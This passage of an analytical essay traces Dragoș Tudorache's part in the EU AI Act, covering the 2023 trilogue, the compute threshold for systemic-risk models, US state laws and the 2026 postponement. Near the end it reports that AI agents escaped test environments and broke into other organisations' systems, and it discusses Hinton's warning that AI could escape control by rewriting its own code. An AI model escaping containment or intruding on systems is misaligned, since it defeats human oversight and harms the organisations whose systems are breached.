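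Tudorache's response was calmer than Zenner's. At a data protection conference in Brussels in mid-November, he described foundation models as one of three "buckets" of unresolved issues, much as he had in October. He had already rejected the governments' main idea in June, when he told Parliament that hoping companies would regulate themselves was "not enough". Voss, who was usually more sympathetic to industry, also rejected the joint paper. Meyer reported his argument that even minimum standards would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. With the centre-right on his side, Tudorache could be confident that Parliament would keep its position.

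The Council was in a weaker position. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), it was unlikely to find a qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models without the three countries. The Commission offered a compromise under which developers of the most powerful models would document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called the compromise "weak sauce" by Parliament's standards and thought the law would probably slip into 2024. A delay would have put the Act at risk, because elections in June would replace both Parliament and the Commission.

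### The December agreement

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended in the early hours of 9 December, after nearly 40 hours of talks.

They agreed on two tiers of rules for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

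The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks the models could create across the EU, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications).

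A developer can estimate this number from the size of the model and the amount of text. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each word-piece in the training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion word-pieces, therefore takes

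6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a twelfth of the threshold, so its developer would normally have only the basic duties. To exceed it, the developer could make the model about three and a half times as large and train it on three and a half times as much text. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around twice the threshold, which fits Tudorache's forecast that the model behind ChatGPT would stay covered.

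Computing power is a practical criterion because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it measures danger only indirectly. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model far below the threshold might still help somebody make the biological hazards that worried Tudorache. To allow for this, the negotiators let the Commission change the threshold or place a smaller model in the upper tier because of its abilities or reach. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

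### What Tudorache gained and gave up

Tudorache's main gain was that binding rules on models survived at all. Commissioner Thierry Breton told the March 2024 plenary that these rules were Parliament's initiative and that the Act would not have been effective without them. Tudorache also got part of the central enforcement he had wanted since 2022. The Commission's new AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU, but national authorities handle most high-risk uses.

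His October forecast was largely accurate. The rules stayed, the strict ones applied to fewer models, and the next trilogue produced the deal, although three weeks later than he had hoped.

Parliament gave up more than the narrower scope he had described. Its June text would have required every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks, involve independent experts and enter the model in a public database. Under the final Act, developers below the upper tier have none of these duties, and those in the upper tier may do the testing themselves. Van Sparrentak told the plenary that she had wanted mandatory testing for all large models "instead of only the largest ones".

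He gave up more on facial recognition. Benifei had said in mid-November that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. The final Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, and find suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, and a country must first pass a law permitting it.

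Those are essentially the three exceptions Lenaers had asked for in June. Tudorache had prepared for this in the Euronews interview, when he pointed out that the centre-right thought the ban went too far and that any deal would have to get through Parliament. Hahn was blunter in March 2024, saying that Parliament had failed to persuade the member states to accept a ban but had secured important legal hurdles.

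### The speech of 12 March 2024

The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) records its final debate on 12 March. Tudorache thanked the Commission, the shadow rapporteurs and Benifei, then said, "We delivered, the EU delivered". He said the Act had pushed AI in a direction "where humans are in control of the technology", and that governments would now have to rethink education, labour markets and warfare.

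Tudorache wanted to link the EU's AI Office with its American and British counterparts in a "strategic triangle" that could grow into a wider network and respond together to unforeseen developments. He also wanted the EU to use its diplomatic and political weight to export its rules. In 2022 he had warned that the EU should not see itself as bestowing a model on the world, but with the law almost finished, he called promoting "the European model of AI governance" a strategic priority.

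He then turned to artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI more intelligent than a human being. He said AI's capabilities would keep growing exponentially and that such a system would raise ethical, moral "and yes, even existential questions". In October he had attributed this kind of language to the companies, but now he used it himself and told Parliament to prepare. He didn't say what the existential questions were, so the speech doesn't establish that he meant human extinction, let alone that he considered it likely.

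He called the Act "a first answer" to those questions. This is fair for the upper tier, because its developers must look for large-scale risks and the recitals include problems of keeping a model under control and aligned with human intentions. But the Act does not stop anyone from building a system more intelligent than people, or set out what should happen if somebody does.

Other negotiators were less satisfied. Voss said the law was right for a leading AI nation, "which we are not", and worried that the EU would become the world's parking-ticket office. Hahn feared that large technology companies would handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Lagodinsky thought the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted but much better than an "AI Wild West".

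Parliament approved the Act the next day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). In his closing speech, Tudorache had asked whether the law was secure enough for a technology moving at such incredible speed, and answered "absolutely, yes". That is hard to reconcile with his warning earlier in the debate that governance would have to adapt to "quantum leaps". The Commission can change the computing threshold by itself, but Parliament and the Council will have to legislate again if such a leap calls for new duties on developers.

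## The case for binding law in Europe and the United States, September 2023 to 2026

Tudorache visited Washington in September 2023, during the trilogues on the AI Act, and argued that voluntary promises from AI companies would not be enough. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made such promises to the Biden White House in July, and eight more followed in September. The companies agreed, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, but Congress had passed no law requiring any of this.

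Tudorache told Axios, an American news outlet, that Europe had passed the GDPR early but had otherwise underestimated the risks of social media, thinking a code of conduct on misinformation would deal with the rest. Six or seven years later, he said, it had learned that voluntary compliance alone achieves nothing. The promises to the White House also relied on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass". He considered them a good start, but only a temporary measure until hard rules arrived.

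Tudorache overstated how badly the voluntary codes had failed. When the Commission checked a similar code, on illegal hate speech, it found that platforms removed 28 percent of the posts reported to them in 2016, 71 percent in 2020 and about 64 percent in 2022. These figures support a more modest claim, that companies do respond to a voluntary code but nobody can make them keep complying. That is enough to support his argument about AI, because a developer competing with rivals can drop a voluntary promise without penalty.

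In July 2025, the European Commission also published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, who can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act, so this code has the legal backing that Tudorache found missing in Washington.

### Had the EU moved too fast?

Axios told Tudorache that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said after his recent forum with technology executives that the EU had moved too fast. "I think we moved just in time", Tudorache replied. He added that the EU "didn't go back and revise", which is hard to reconcile with Parliament's late addition of rules for foundation models.

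Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, blames some of the law's problems on the arrival of ChatGPT in the middle of the process, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* In Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he says he would now recommend starting sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses, and building up supervision gradually. He thinks a law that spans every industry inevitably ends up too broad. Tudorache had told Axios that the Americans might well take a sectoral route, but treated this as a minor difference.

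The other common objection is that regulation harms innovation. The Irish Times (2024) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, asked what the point was of being "the first to regulate if you are the last to innovate". Silicon Continent points out that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three.

Tudorache defended the law in a keynote on 5 June 2024 at a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. IAPP (2024) reported that he thought the law had come at the right time, as AI was reaching mainstream use, and that its rules gave industry a sense of direction without hampering innovation. Two years later he again argued that regulation and innovation are compatible, noting that governments regulate car brakes and seat belts, aircraft and medicines, yet all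 three industries keep innovating. He added that people board a plane because they trust the rules behind it.

The model counts are weak evidence against him, because the Act's rules for models did not apply until August 2025. Some investors may have held back because they expected the rules, but the United States was already well ahead.

But his analogy shows only that an industry can innovate under strict rules, not that the AI Act's rules are well made. Carmakers know how to test a brake, whereas companies preparing for the Act's high-risk rules were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the Commission now thinks some compliance costs could exceed its original estimates, which put the maximum for a company at €10,000. Niestadt also reports that some scholars expect the Act's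 transparency duties to slow innovation, while others think legal clarity will make companies more confident.

### The prediction about American law

Tudorache guessed that when the Americans finished their process, the result would "not be very different from ours". In an interview published by Governance Intelligence, he gave two reasons why other countries would follow Europe. One was the Brussels effect, which he attributed to the size of the European market. The other was that people outside Europe were also worried about AI and were asking their governments to act.

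He repeated the prediction in May 2024 on *Iran, Surprise UK Elections, AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast One Decision, co-hosted by Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6. Dearlove told him that Americans resented the EU for setting the rules for a technology they had largely developed themselves. Tudorache would not call this a tension. He said the two sides differed only on how to address the risks, and asked his hosts to underline the word "still" in "where we still differ". He said the two sides had resolved their doubts through dialogue, including in the TTC.

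The TTC had held its last meeting the month before, in Leuven, Belgium, and the Trump administration did not revive it. In March 2025 Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, described "difficult times for transatlantic relations", above all on digital topics, in CSIS's *The Future of Transatlantic Digital Collaboration with EU Commissioner Michael McGrath* (2025). Tudorache had wanted to build on the TTC since 2021, and it had been the obvious place to write the common standards in his three-layer scheme.

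Federal policy at first seemed to prove Tudorache right. In October 2023, a month after his visit, Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. But Schumer's working group produced a policy roadmap in May 2024, not a bill, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress had still not passed a general law on AI models when Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Tudorache misjudged where American politics was heading, but the revocation of Biden's order supports his case for legislation, because a president cannot revoke a statute alone.

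The states have come closer to his prediction. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) the one in Illinois. Their main duties compare with the EU's as follows:

| Law | Duties apply from | What large developers must do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, secure them and report serious incidents | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
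| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No annual independent audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

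All four turn some promises of the kind the companies gave Biden into legal duties, which is what Tudorache had asked for. Illinois goes further than the EU in one respect, since the final AI Act lets developers do their own testing.

But the state laws are much narrower. They depend heavily on safety plans that the companies write themselves, and their penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The state laws also have few rules on uses such as hiring and lending, which take up most of the AI Act.

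Public concern probably explains US state AI laws better than the Brussels effect does. Companies can follow EU rules everywhere without a state law requiring it, but state legislators answer to the worried voters Tudorache described.

### Extreme risk after the vote

On One Decision, Tudorache went further on extreme risk than he had in Parliament. He said he had taken up AI partly because of "what many call the existential threats", as well as the everyday risks. That matches the story about Bostrom's book that he told MIT Technology Review the month before.

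The podcast's other host, Julia Macfarlane, asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could outsmart people within a few years and escape their control, perhaps by rewriting its own code. Tudorache said he shared Hinton's concern and thought there was not much time left, though he did not know whether it would be one year or four. He had earlier let the companies voice such fears or spoken of them vaguely, but this time he endorsed a specific warning about losing control of AI.

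His description of the danger was confused. He expected artificial general intelligence to differ from existing algorithms by reaching a certain "level of consciousness", but Hinton's scenario does not require a conscious machine. A system that pursues a goal and can change its own code could be hard to stop whether or not it is conscious, and a government that waited for signs of consciousness might act too late.

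Tudorache wanted governments to use the coming AI summits in Seoul and Paris to prepare for a point beyond which they would not let AI advance, or would allow it only in a controlled environment. In his view, China would have to take part because the decision would concern everyone. This went much further than the 2023 open letter, which asked for preliminary principles. He did not say who would detect that a developer had reached the limit or how anyone would enforce it. Governments set no such limit at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

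He also admitted that the AI Act was "not yet equipped" for that moment. Ten weeks earlier he had assured Parliament that the law was secure enough.

Macfarlane also pressed him on lobbying. She quoted Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, who said that the big technology companies "got what they asked for". Tudorache challenged anyone to show him which part of the text was a win for the companies. He said OpenAI would be in the top tier, with the longer list of duties. He also gave a good reason for imposing duties on models at all, which was that a fault in one model can spread to the many applications built on it. He was right about OpenAI, but the final Act requires less of developers than Parliament's June 2023 text did, so the companies had gained something.

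After leaving Parliament, he returned to CSIS for an episode of its AI Policy Podcast. *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache* (16 September 2024) lists the Act's timetable, the balance between innovation and regulation, the future of the AI Office, and AI's growing demand for energy as topics, but not extreme risk.

### "A tool in your hands"

In May 2026 Tudorache, by then an adviser at the Commission, took questions online from Romanian teenagers. Burcă published the conversation in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with*. Tudorache told them that work on the Act had begun with concerns about discrimination, particularly by recruitment software that learned old prejudices from its training data and amplified them. He then repeated his argument about social media, this time using the example of terrorist propaganda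 during the years of Islamic State. He said the platforms had made "beautiful promises" then and were still not doing enough ten years later.

Asked whether young people should fear AI or be enthusiastic about it, he said they should certainly not be afraid. He said they might reasonably worry about their careers, as his own teenage children did, but he believed AI would create more opportunities than risks, as earlier technologies had. He said it would remain "a tool in your hands" however sophisticated it became.

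The interview's tone is very different from that of the 2023 open letter or his warning about home-made biological hazards. The contrast with May 2024 is even sharper, because someone who shares Hinton's concern cannot also be sure that AI will remain a tool. He may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that he was talking to 16- and 17-year-olds about their future, and few adults would bring up losing control of AI in that setting. The interview is therefore better evidence of how he wants the public to feel about AI than of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

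He also told them that people should feel safer in Europe than in the United States, because algorithms on the European market come with guarantees and anyone harmed by one can seek redress. His examples were a bank, a school and an insurance company. The AI Act treats important decisions in these fields as high-risk, but the rules for them were not yet in force, and that month negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them. The GDPR gave Europeans some protection by limiting fully automated decisions about individuals, but they did not have the guarantees he described.

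### Postponed rules and new powers

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Niestadt, it did so because standards and guidance were not ready and member states were late in naming enforcement authorities. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

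Tudorache had partly anticipated this in 2022, when he doubted that every government could find enough experts. The Commission's proposal would have the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a small step towards the central enforcement he had wanted.

Caroli warned in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that if lawmakers missed the August deadline, the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and lending to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

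For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The Act does not apply retroactively, so a hiring tool that a company puts on the market before December 2027 may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless the company changes it significantly. Caroli gave this example to Tech Policy Press, and Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the Act's former shadow rapporteurs, called the provision "a loophole". The provision gives companies a reason to launch systems early and leave them unchanged, even if a newer version would treat applicants more fairly.

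The rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By then the risks were less hypothetical, because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

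Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The exemption resembles Tudorache's 2022 idea of "regulation free" code, but his rule would have stopped exempting these agents once they escaped and affected other people.

In September 2026, when researchers in Silicon Valley warned that AI could escape control and cause human extinction, officials in Brussels took this as confirmation that the EU had been right to regulate, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți* (2026). Tudorache's admission in 2024 that the Act was not equipped for such a moment is a reason to be less confident. He appears to have said nothing in public about the postponement or the escaped agents. He advises one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, so he would find it awkward to criticise a delay the Commission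 proposed or to comment on companies it may be about to investigate.
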